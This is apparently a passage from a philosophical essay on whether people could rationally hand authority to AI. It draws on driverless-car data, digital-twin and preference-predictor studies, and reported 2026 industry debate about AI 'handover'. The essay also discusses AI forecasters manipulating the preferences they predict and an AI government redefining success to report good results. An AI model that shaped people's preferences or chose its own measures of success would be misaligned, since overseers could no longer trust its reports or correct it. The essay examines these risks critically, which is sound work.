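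None of these philosophers was discussing AI, but we can apply their tests to it. No one has lived under broad AI government, but some people have lived with parts of it, and their reports might put the rest of us in something like Krishnamurthy's pink room.

Passengers in driverless cars are the closest match to customers of the Mystery Closet, because they have a short, repeatable experience and can say afterwards whether they were glad of it. A nervous person can look for reports from other nervous people. We can also watch what passengers do, as Dougherty and colleagues do when they infer that a dog bounding about on a beach is happy. A passenger who keeps booking driverless rides when other cars are available probably doesn't mind them. This evidence gives us some knowledge of how it feels to trust a machine with one's life, which carries over to broader delegation. But passengers still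 choose where to go, and under broad delegation AI might choose that too.

Workers managed by algorithms know more about being subject to decisions. Software may assign their shifts, rate their work and influence whether they keep their jobs, and it may do so for years. They could tell us what it is like to have no human manager to argue with, and whether they have started to care about whatever the software rewards. But someone who fears a bad rating may not speak freely, and a survey of current staff would miss those who hated the system enough to leave. Staying in the job isn't good evidence that workers are content either, because people need the money. The software also serves the employer, so a miserable worker may be suffering more from the employer's aims than from automation. Comparing them with similar workers under human managers at the same firm would help separate the two causes.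 Even then, we would not learn how people would feel about an AI system that governed for their benefit.

Medicine is closer to that case, because the system is supposed to serve the patient. Patients treated with AI can say whether they understood what was happening, whether they felt respected and whether they minded depending on a judgment they couldn't check, all of which is relevant to broader delegation. But they are in a poor position to say whether the diagnosis was right, and some may not know that AI had any part in it. Where a doctor makes the final decision, patients can't report what it is like to be under AI's authority, because the AI only gave advice. Patients and doctors also largely agree that the aim is to make the patient well. A government has to choose between aims on which people disagree, and we can learn little from satisfied patients about how it feels when an AI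 settles such a disagreement against you.

People ruled by unelected experts or foreign powers have experienced authority on the right scale. They know what it is like when someone they did not choose and cannot vote out decides their laws and their children's schooling. But Moss's problem is severe here. A colonial official's clerk and a political prisoner lived under the same government, and an average of their reports would describe neither life. Harman's warning applies too, because people who grew up under such a regime may be attached to the lives it gave them, even if another government would have served them better. Their rulers also grew old and needed soldiers and clerks who might stop obeying. An AI government might be less cruel than a foreign governor but much harder to outlast, and former colonial subjects can't tell us how people would weigh one against the other.

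Krishnamurthy's approach would combine these reports. That gives a better picture than imagination alone, but none of the four groups could describe living with AI authority over work, medicine and law at once. A worker whom the software treats unfairly can complain to friends, vote for a new labour law or look for another employer, and a patient can get a second opinion. If AI had authority over all three areas, people might have nowhere to turn that did not depend on it. Life under broad delegation would then differ from the four groups' experiences combined, and that difference might matter more than any one of those experiences.

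### What reports can support now

Reports can already support delegating some tasks to AI. They are most useful when many different kinds of people have tried the arrangement, agree on what a good result would be, and were free to stop. They should also cover people who did stop. Someone considering a driverless taxi or an AI assistant for their tax return may well have such reports, or be able to get them.

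For an individual who wants to let AI run most of their life on terms they can cancel, the evidence leaves a wide range of reasonable estimates of how things would turn out. They can still rationally begin a short trial if it would be worth having even on the more pessimistic estimates, perhaps because they could easily bear the worst result. Existing reports can't support an irrevocable handover by a society. The groups whose experience comes closest have been through only parts of such a handover, and on some reasonable estimates it would be a disaster.

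### Creating the missing witnesses

A pilot community could fill part of this gap. Several thousand volunteers might let AI run their town's budget, schools and courts for ten years, under a national government that could end the experiment. Researchers could compare the town with a similar one that received the same money and attention but governed itself. They could record beforehand what the residents hoped for. Later, they could ask the residents for their reasons, as Harman recommends, without letting the AI conduct the interviews. They would also need to follow up with residents who left.

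The main weakness would be that people who volunteer to live under AI probably differ from people who would refuse, just as women who want an epidural may differ from those who decline one. If 90% of residents were glad they had joined, that would be encouraging for someone with a similar temperament, but a person who had always dreaded the idea could not assume the figure applied to them. Drawing lots among the volunteers would make the comparison between the towns fairer, but we would still learn nothing about people who never applied. Researchers could try to recruit sceptics, though the most determined opponents would presumably stay away.

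A bad result would therefore be more informative than a good one. If even enthusiasts became unhappy, and the cause was not a fault that engineers could easily fix, we would have little reason to expect reluctant citizens to do better. A good result would justify a larger trial with a more varied population, if the AI system was similar enough to the one in the pilot.

No pilot of this kind could produce reports from people who have lived through an irrevocable handover. Its residents would know that the national government could intervene and that they could move away, and their contentment might depend partly on that knowledge. To learn what life is like without that assurance, researchers would have to remove it permanently. The residents would then already be living under the arrangement that the pilot was meant to help others decide whether to accept.

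## Using AI to predict what a person will later prefer

Nobody has lived under a broad handover to AI, but AI might be able to forecast how a particular person would value it. A system with access to someone's emails and diaries, and to data on how millions of people responded to major life changes, could perhaps supply the value missing from Paul's table. Researchers have begun to build such systems for more modest purposes.

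### Predicting what a patient would want

The most developed proposal comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a brain injury. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In hard cases like this, relatives guess the patient's wishes only slightly better than chance. An earlier proposal was to survey the public and predict a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age and background, but critics objected that this would not reflect the patient's own values.

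Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Engineers would further train a language model on the patient's emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors could use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what she would choose and how sure she would be.

Nobody has finished building a P4, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics. The closest is the prototype in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used simpler methods and data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. It predicted whether participants would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, with up to 70.6% accuracy, and did better than their own partners.

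That result is useful to hospitals, but it concerns what people now say about a future emergency. A person facing a transformative choice needs to know what they will think afterwards. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* draws this distinction and cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their wishes about end-of-life care. Earp and colleagues suggest checking predictions against what patients say after they recover, but concede that this would not always settle the matter, because serious illness can itself be transformative.

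### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that has enough information about one person to answer new questions as that person would. In an early study, Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people and measured the twins' accuracy relative to how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 83% on this measure for a general social survey, or 86% with survey answers added. But a model that knew only each person's demographics scored 74%. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions, scored about 88% on other questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions that such scores don't establish how far twins can replace asking people.

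In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They invited 1,784 people from that dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and asked each person's twin the same questions. In the results below, an accuracy of 1 means no error, and the correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would answer higher or lower than others.

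| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Knowing 500 things about someone barely improved accuracy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) helps explain why. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from that average. In all four datasets examined, predicting the average for everyone beat the language model. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in their departures persisted, so the departures were not just noise. Most of this lasting variation was specific to the question, like one person's liking for jazz. The model recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

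Most of these tests concern opinions and small decisions. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested predictions of life satisfaction, which is closer to what a chooser wants to know. Six recent models predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries from their circumstances and attitudes. All six reproduced the tendency of richer people to be more satisfied, but understated the spread in satisfaction among people with similar incomes by 24% to 60%. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found a related weakness in older models, which often gave middling personality scores to people at the extremes. If a forecast of life under AI had this fault, it would probably understate how many people would be miserable.

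Predicting change over time is even harder. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) tested 36 models and found that they captured the direction of psychological change better than its size.

### Meeting a future self

Some researchers let people talk to a simulated version of their older selves. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were weighing real decisions, such as whether to go to medical school. Most of them spent at least seven minutes talking with an aged portrait of themselves, which used a clone of their voice and spoke as if they had chosen one of the options thirty years earlier. Of those who talked with a future self for each option, 34% changed their choice, compared with 11% of those who only thought the decision over. When the system generated a third option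 and a future self to match, 20% chose that option, compared with 3% of those who had thought it over alone.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these future selves "simulations, not prophecies", and they designed every imagined future to turn out well. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 92 people and found that those who thought their future self more persuasive tended to feel more connected to it afterwards. Both experiments measured how the conversations affected participants, not whether the future selves were accurate, which would take thirty years to find out.

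### Villiger's argument

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that improving the models behind these results would not be enough. He assumes an unbiased AI system that draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist, but claims that the data needed for a transformative choice do not exist.

Different people's utilities have no shared zero or unit, so if someone reports that their new life is worth 7, nobody else can tell from the number how good that life is. To convert the 7 to their own scale, a chooser needs two anchors, which are outcomes whose values are known on both people's scales.

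| | Witness's scale | Chooser's scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coffee | 2 | 10 |
| Tea | 4 | 20 |
| New life | 7 | 35 |

For both coffee and tea, the chooser's number is five times the witness's, so the witness's 7 becomes 35 for the chooser. With coffee alone, the chooser couldn't have known whether to multiply by 5 or add 8, and adding 8 would have given 15.

The translation also assumes that the difference between coffee and tea matters equally to both people. If the chooser is passionate about tea and the witness hardly notices the difference, the calculation assigns the new life a high value because of the chooser's passion for tea. According to Villiger, suitable anchors do not seem to exist.

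Researchers can instead ask people to rate how much they liked an outcome, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". But people may use these words differently, the steps between them may be unequal, and liking is only part of an outcome's value. Researchers can also predict choices directly, as Netflix does with films. This works when people's choices reveal what they value. In a transformative choice, people don't know what the options are worth to them, so their choices reveal much less.

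Villiger then supposes that we could solve these problems, and asks whether a P4 would predict from the chooser's own values. Suppose its data show that a woman watches a lot of baby videos. This helps predict how she would value parenthood only if people who watch such videos tend to enjoy being parents, and we can learn that only from other people's lives. Her data just place her in a narrower reference class. Alternatively, the P4 might find a pattern in her own past, such as that she is usually happiest with options she wrote about warmly beforehand. That pattern is hers, but it comes from things like jobs and holidays and may not hold for parenthood.

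Villiger argues that a forecast rests either on how other people value the outcome or on how the chooser values something else, and that if the two conflict, the chooser has no obvious way to decide between them.

Even an accurate forecast of her later preferences and how her values would change would not settle how much weight those preferences deserve. Villiger says this is a normative question, which cannot be answered by prediction. He also considers a twin that has "lived through" parenthood in simulation, and doubts that she would get to know her future self any better by talking to it than by talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

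### Would accuracy be enough?

The dilemma is less damaging if the forecasts are accurate. Mary could rationally enter the Mystery Closet because of a flyer that didn't explain why anyone valued what was inside. A doctor makes no mistake by using other patients' results to predict that a drug will help you. If a forecaster had correctly predicted how thousands of people would value parenthood, including people who differed from the average, a prospective parent could reasonably rely on its forecast. Villiger objects that we can't learn from such a forecast why we would value the outcome. Many people would want to know why, but they don't need to in order to calculate expected utility.

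Forecasters could also avoid part of the measurement problem by asking witnesses about gambles. A parent can say how large a risk of the worst outcome they would accept to have their family again, and their answer doesn't depend on the choice of a zero or unit. But the answer still reflects the values that parenthood gave them, so the question of how to weigh later preferences remains.

Better models could therefore weaken the first half of the dilemma, at least for changes that many people have been through. Ahn and colleagues found information in people's records that the language models had missed. In Twin-2K-500, a simple statistical regression explained 15% of the variation in people's departures from the average, while the language model explained 5%. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany, and it was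 three times as good as the best comparison method at predicting life events together with their timing. However, it does not predict how people will value those events. More training also does not always help. When researchers trained two models further on many participants' answers, both became worse at predicting what was distinctive about each person.

Predicting what people will prefer after a first handover of control to AI is much harder. The regression could learn from other people's answers to the same question, and people's own earlier answers to that question recovered 58% of the lasting variation. Nobody can yet give either kind of answer about life under broad AI authority.

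A far more capable system might not need such answers, because it might predict people's reactions from a deep understanding of human motivation, as an engineer can predict how a new bridge design will behave. Villiger's argument doesn't rule this out. But engineers trust their methods because those methods worked on earlier bridges, and the system would need a comparable record before anyone could tell whether its predictions were more than confident guesses.

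Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much weight a person should give to their present and later values. Suppose a citizen is told that life under AI would be worth −20 by their present values and 60 by the values they would hold after ten years of it. They could believe both figures and still not know whether to accept.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this problem. They asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary.

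### Forecasts that make themselves true

Predicting a person's preferences may itself change them. Sharadin notes in *Predicting and Preferring* that a forecast can be made more accurate by changing either the forecast or the world. Training that rewards only accuracy rewards both equally. A weather model can't change the weather, but a film service that predicts you will like thrillers will show you more of them, and people tend to grow fond of what they see often.

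Sharadin imagines a doctor whose software has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor offers gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, to protect the software's accuracy score. Hospitals can prevent this by making sure doctors gain nothing from the score. Sharadin knows of no comparable way to establish that a trained model has no incentive to shape patients' preferences, and thinks developers must find one before anyone tests preference predictors on patients.

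After a broad handover, a forecaster could have far more influence over people than a film service does. Suppose an AI system predicted that 90% of citizens would be content, and then ran their schools, news and workplaces. It might bring about the contentment it had predicted, even if nobody intended this, because developers who repeatedly adjusted it to reduce its errors could end up rewarding it for influencing people. The forecast would be accurate, but it would be poor evidence that citizens had been right to accept the handover. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to trust a forecaster only if the forecaster did not help to produce the result.

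### Advice on its own promotion

An AI system has no stake in how someone would value parenthood, but if it forecasts how they would value life under AI, a favourable answer could bring more authority to the system or more income to its developer. We therefore shouldn't rely on its forecast alone. Villiger doesn't address this problem because he assumes that the AI is unbiased.

The bias could arise even if the system had no desire for power. A company that sells AI delegation would have a commercial reason to prefer a forecaster that encouraged customers to delegate more. If it kept whichever version won the most customers, it could unintentionally end up with an over-optimistic forecaster. Well-intentioned designers could also introduce the bias. Poonsiriwong and colleagues made every future turn out well to help young people imagine their options, but the same design would be seriously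 misleading if one of the options were handing control to an AI.

### Safeguards

Independent forecasters would help with both problems. An organisation with nothing to gain from a handover could build the forecaster, and neither it nor its model would have any part in running the new arrangement. Several forecasters would be better than one, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so we shouldn't give their agreement too much weight.

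In a trial of delegation, researchers could also tell half the participants their forecasts and withhold the forecasts from the other half until the end. If the forecasts came true more often for the people who had heard them, the forecasts probably influenced the result.

Forecasters should also show first that they can predict the effects of smaller changes. Before a firm hands its staff scheduling to AI, or a volunteer lets an AI system run their finances for a year, a forecaster could record predictions of how each person will value the result and how their priorities will change. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) already describes models that predict how values in China and the United States shift from one wave of a survey to the next, though only for groups. Emigration and parenthood would test forecasts of deeper changes, and many people go through them every year.

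A forecaster that predicted mild satisfaction for everyone might get a high average score and still miss all the people who most needed a warning. Ahn and colleagues' work suggests that a forecaster should have to be more accurate than guessing the average answer. Its score should also depend partly on whether it identified the people who turned out to be unhappy. Similarly, if someone consults simulated future selves about delegating to AI, those selves should include some who regret it.

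If an AI had done well in tests of predicting what people later prefer, a person should give its forecast some weight when deciding whether to begin a trial they can cancel. They could compare the forecast with their own experience and stop if it was wrong. The same record would be much weaker support for an irrevocable handover of control because, like reports from a pilot community, it would come from people who could still leave.

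## Deciding on outcomes and moral duties, not on what life will be like

Some critics try to fill the blank in Paul's table with reports and forecasts, while others leave it blank and argue that people often have enough other reasons to decide. A king who needs an heir can choose to have a child without wondering what fatherhood is like, and so can a farmer who needs more workers. Reuter and Messerli (2018) point out in *Transformative Decisions* that Paul accepts both cases. Her argument applies only when what the experience is like plays the central role in the choice, so its scope depends on how often people choose on that basis.

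### How much the unknown value has to count

Reuter and Messerli ask how important an unknown value must be before it prevents a rational choice. In their example, a woman deciding whether to have a child considers her partner's wishes, the cost and what parenthood would be like for her. She gives these considerations weights that add up to 1, then scores each option from 0 to 1 on each consideration. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one scores 1 and not having one scores 0. Her finances are stable but not ideal, so both options score 0.5 on cost. She can't score what parenthood would be like. The table shows each score multiplied by its weight.

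| Consideration | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| What it would be like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 1.00 | at least 0.575 | at most 0.425 |

Having a child would still be the better option even if what parenthood is like counted entirely against it, so she can choose rationally without knowing what it is like. In general, an unknown consideration doesn't prevent a rational choice when the known ones favour one option by at least the unknown one's weight. An unknown consideration that weighs more than all the others combined will always prevent a rational choice. Otherwise, whether it does depends on how far the others favour the same option. If cost had counted fully against having a child, the known considerations would have favoured having one by only 0.05, and the unknown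 0.25 could have reversed the result.

To find out what weights people use, Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to imagine deciding whether to have a child and to rate six considerations from 0 to 10. Imagining what parenthood would feel like averaged 7.68, or 17% of the total weight. Discussing the decision with a partner, the cost and the fit with other goals each averaged slightly more, but not significantly. The survey didn't ask which way each consideration pointed, so Reuter and Messerli worked through all 32 ways in which the other five could count for or against having a child. On average, the unknown value of what parenthood feels like could change the decision in 35% of them, which left about a 65% chance of a rational choice.

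They also asked people to choose between living on Earth under alien rule and starting again on an unknown planet. This is perhaps the closest any such survey has come to asking about a handover. In this case, what life would be like received the highest average rating, but the chance of a rational choice was still 59%.

These percentages are less informative than they look. Participants rated six considerations, so each would get 17% if all were rated the same, and a shorter list might have given a much higher figure. The model's results also change sharply near 17%. If the other five considerations have equal weight, an unknown value with just under a sixth of the total weight never prevents a rational choice, while one with just over a sixth prevents it in 20 of the 32 combinations. Finally, the weights limit how much the unknown value can matter. Paul worries that it may turn out so high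 or low that it outweighs everything else, and a rating given beforehand can't rule that out.

Paul also replies that people do choose parenthood partly by imagining it. In a passage that Reuter and Messerli quote, she says that what parenthood is like plays the central role in the decision, "if not the only role". She means this broadly, as the value of lived experience, including how we would experience ourselves. Someone who asks whether a child fits their goals may be picturing a life without their career, and so may also be weighing what life would be like. Reuter and Messerli checked for overlap and found that ratings for imagining parenthood correlated only with ratings for talking to a partner, and only weakly. But this doesn't show that participants thought about the considerations separately.

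Paul is probably right about the way many people now choose parenthood, but it doesn't follow that they have to choose that way, or that a government should. The useful part of Reuter and Messerli's reply is its condition: other reasons can settle a transformative choice if they are strong enough and mostly favor the same option.

### Leaving a bad situation

One such reason is that the present is unbearable. In a 2015 paper on gender transition, the philosopher Rachel McKinnon argued that someone's present life may be so bad that it is rational to leave it for a new one without knowing what the new one will be like. Such a person needs only good reason to think that the new life will be better, not an exact value for it.

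The same reasoning would allow a dying patient to let an AI system direct an experimental treatment. Some people who build AI apply it to the whole world. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying.

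The lab employee is comparing two predictions, whereas the person in McKinnon's case knows from daily experience what they are leaving. The employee also leaves out the option of keeping control, because he assumes that nobody can now prevent superintelligence and that a handover must follow. If the two possibilities he compares were the only ones, it would be hard to disagree with him.

### The duty to save lives

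A more common argument for handing authority to AI looks to the future and does not depend on the present being so bad. Mills reports that its supporters expect a time when AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person. They argue that refusing to hand over control would then be irrational, or even unethical.

We can fill in the reasoning with an analogy. A parent who insisted on setting a child's broken leg at home, when a surgeon was available, would wrong the child, however much the parent valued making their own decisions. A society that insisted on making decisions about its members' lives, when AI would make better ones, would wrong them in the same way. This reasoning avoids Paul's problem, because nobody has to imagine life under AI to know that fewer deaths are better. Officials could also offer this reason to everyone affected, which they could not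 do with curiosity.

Some supporters would let AI do much more than save lives. In a passage that Teslo quotes, the writer Scott Alexander considers a godlike AI that people are convinced is fully aligned, meaning roughly that it has the goals it should have. He would prefer to let such an AI choose a direction for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned.

### The dispute of November 2026

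On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said publicly in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

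Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* (Nash, 2026) quotes his post. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He sees automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as different. He thinks it will often be desirable and save many lives, but warned that it could also eliminate jobs, alienate people and make AI harder to control.

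The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. The February remark is compatible with the denial if "life-critical cases" means things like surgery, but not if it also covers government decisions in a war or an epidemic.

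Leaders of rival companies also spoke against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be "okay" with one, but also warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Castro observes that Altman and Amodei say they want much the same thing. All three men publicly oppose government by AI, so their public dispute is mostly about whose opposition is sincere and how much to automate short of that.

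Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that many people in the industry expect AI to take over. He calls this expectation "the silent consensus" and published a version of his Harvard lecture on it as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share the view because they think a takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the view, arguing that anyone who held it five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he concedes that he could be wrong if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

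The argument that people have a duty to cede control to AI because it would save lives depends on their having a choice, so it is hard to reconcile with the argument that a handover is inevitable. If a handover will happen whatever anyone does, people have no decision to make about it, and supporters can't criticize them for refusing.

### What driverless cars have shown

Supporters of that argument often cite driverless cars, where the evidence is good. In September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 82% fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds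 that the cars had driven 271 million miles and that the gains were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in July. Its study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

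Such comparisons depend on estimating how often people would have crashed on the same roads. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The average may also hide differences between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to Austin as an apparent exception. But even if Waymo had estimated twice as many human crashes as there would really have been, its cars would still have had about 64% fewer crashes than human drivers.

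There is less evidence about deaths. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). But Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. The cars almost certainly injure far fewer people, but they haven't driven far enough for anyone to measure directly how many lives they save.

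This is a strong reason to let the cars carry passengers. Mills reports that supporters go further and conclude that people should drive far less, "if at all". A ban on human driving would need another argument, because legislators would have to weigh the injuries prevented against the freedom of people who want to drive, and they can't do that by counting crashes.

### From driving to governing

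Nearly everyone agrees on what a good drive is, so engineers, insurers and regulators can all judge a car by the same measure. Governments, however, have to choose between measures. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of two programmes. The first would save 1,000 people, who would each live another five years. The second would save 300 people, who would each live another forty. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (12,000 compared with 5,000). Even if an AI system predicted both results perfectly, the ministry would still have to decide whether lives or years of life mattered more.

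Governments also weigh deaths against other things. A government that cared only about preventing deaths would ban motorcycles, alcohol and mountaineering. An AI's record of preventing deaths better than people do is therefore evidence of skill at one part of governing, and we can't learn from it how much the other parts should count.

If AI also chose how to measure success, its record would be much weaker evidence that it governed better than people would have. A driverless car can't improve its safety record by persuading pedestrians that injuries don't matter, but an AI government could decide that years of life were what counted, increase them and report success with accurate figures.

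Supporters could reply that people would choose the aims and AI would only pursue them. That arrangement is much easier to defend, and it fits Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks. But legislators often agree on an aim only because it is vague. Telling an AI system to protect public health at reasonable cost would leave it most of the hard choices. Governments may also hand over many tasks without anyone considering their combined effect. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as already pervading democratic government, largely without people's notice or consent.

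Lives can depend on a decision whether it is a task or a part of governing. Air traffic control is a task because everyone agrees on the aim, while deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic is part of governing because people disagree about how much children's education should count against the lives of the old.

### Governing ourselves and deciding for others

If we set aside what life will be like, we have to consider moral reasons against a handover as well as those in favour. One reason against it is that self-government may be good in itself. A colony's foreign governor might keep people healthier than their own leaders would. The colonists could accept this and still say that the governor has no right to rule them. They would be making a claim about what they are owed, not just expressing a preference for deciding for themselves even if the results are worse.

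In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) similarly thinks that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy. He also thinks people could lose their power even if they kept voting, because rulers would depend far less on the public's cooperation if machines did the fighting and produced the state's revenue.

Voters can dismiss a government together, even if a single voter among millions hardly governs anything. An irrevocable handover would take that power from all of them.

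Another moral reason concerns people who never agreed to cede control. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in, and Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, says nobody voted for the race to replace people with machines. We do sometimes decide for others without asking, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient because the danger is immediate and the patient would almost certainly want to live. The patient can refuse further treatment after waking up. Officials facing a sudden disaster might have a similar excuse for giving AI emergency powers, but not for making those powers permanent.

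A referendum would only partly help. People who lose an ordinary vote can try to win the next one, which is a large part of why it is fair to hold them to the result. People who lost a vote on an irrevocable handover would not get another chance, and those born later would have had no vote at all.

These moral reasons also bring back Paul's problem. Reuter and Messerli don't discuss AI, but we can apply their method to a handover. Suppose saved lives have a weight of 0.40, self-government 0.35 and what life under AI would be like 0.25. If saved lives count fully in favour and self-government fully against, the known considerations favour a handover by only 0.05. What life under AI would be like is unknown, and its weight of 0.25 is enough to reverse that result. Someone who cares about both lives and self-government may therefore be unable to decide without knowing what that life would be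 like.

The weights people give these considerations might change too. After years under AI control, they might care less about governing themselves. Reuter and Messerli found that parents and non-parents gave the considerations similar weights, apart from cost, which is some evidence that parenthood doesn't change the weights much. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for ceding control to AI.

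### Could saving lives outweigh self-government?

To some extent it already does. Democracies impose quarantines, and people who die of preventable diseases lose their say in how they are governed. If the only alternative to a handover were extinction, Amodei's "never" would be very hard to defend.

But the duty to save lives supports giving AI authority only if the authority itself saves lives. An AI system could discover a cancer drug without also running the hospitals. The figures below are invented to show the relevant comparison.

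| Who decides | Preventable deaths a year |
|---|---:|
| People alone | 100,000 |
| People with AI advice | 30,000 |
| AI, with authority people can take back | 20,000 |
| AI, with authority people can't take back | 20,000 |

AI advice would save 70,000 lives a year compared with people deciding alone, and revocable authority would save another 10,000. Making that authority irrevocable would save nobody else, yet a supporter could truthfully say that the irrevocable handover saves 80,000. In reality, irrevocable authority might save some extra lives, because people might panic and take back revocable authority that was working well. To show this, supporters would have to compare the two kinds of authority. Driverless cars don't provide that comparison, because passengers and regulators can still stop using them.

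Anyone who cares about saving lives also has to consider mistakes that people could not correct. Suppose a worldwide irrevocable handover saved 10,000 more lives a year than a revocable one, or a million lives over a hundred years. There are about eight billion people, so if the irrevocable handover raised the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000, the expected deaths would outnumber the lives saved.

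Supporters could reply that human control is dangerous too, since people might start a nuclear war. That is a serious reply, because if human control were more dangerous, the same arithmetic would favour AI. Insurers can estimate crash rates because cars make millions of similar trips, but nobody has a comparable record for the end of civilization. Without one, no one could confidently detect a difference of 1 in 8,000.

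### Which delegation this can justify

The argument from outcomes works well for delegating tasks, provided that people agree on what a good result is and independent researchers have compared AI's results with those of people doing the same work, including people who use AI as an adviser. Driving comes close to meeting these conditions in cities where self-driving cars have a long record.

The case for broad but revocable delegation is more limited. If AI had passed such tests in running the power grid, dispatching ambulances and distributing vaccines, a legislature could reasonably let it do all three. Those tests would not show that AI should decide how much to spend on each, so elected representatives should keep that decision, and someone independent of the AI should check the results. Individuals can go further with their own affairs because they can choose their own aims. Someone whose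 present life is bad enough could reasonably let AI run most of it, as long as they could take back control.

No evidence now available would justify an irrevocable handover on these grounds. Its supporters would have to show that keeping the power to take back authority would lead to a great many deaths, and explain why that would entitle them to bind people who never agreed. Another hundred million miles of safe driving would not establish either point.

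## Asking which preferences one wants to have

Someone torn between saving lives and governing themselves can still ask which of these concerns they want to keep. Some philosophers suggest making transformative choices by answering this kind of question.

### Preferences about preferences

Consider a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. Wanting the cigarette is a first-order preference, because it compares smoking with not smoking. Wishing that she didn't want it is a higher-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. If A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, we can write the two as follows:

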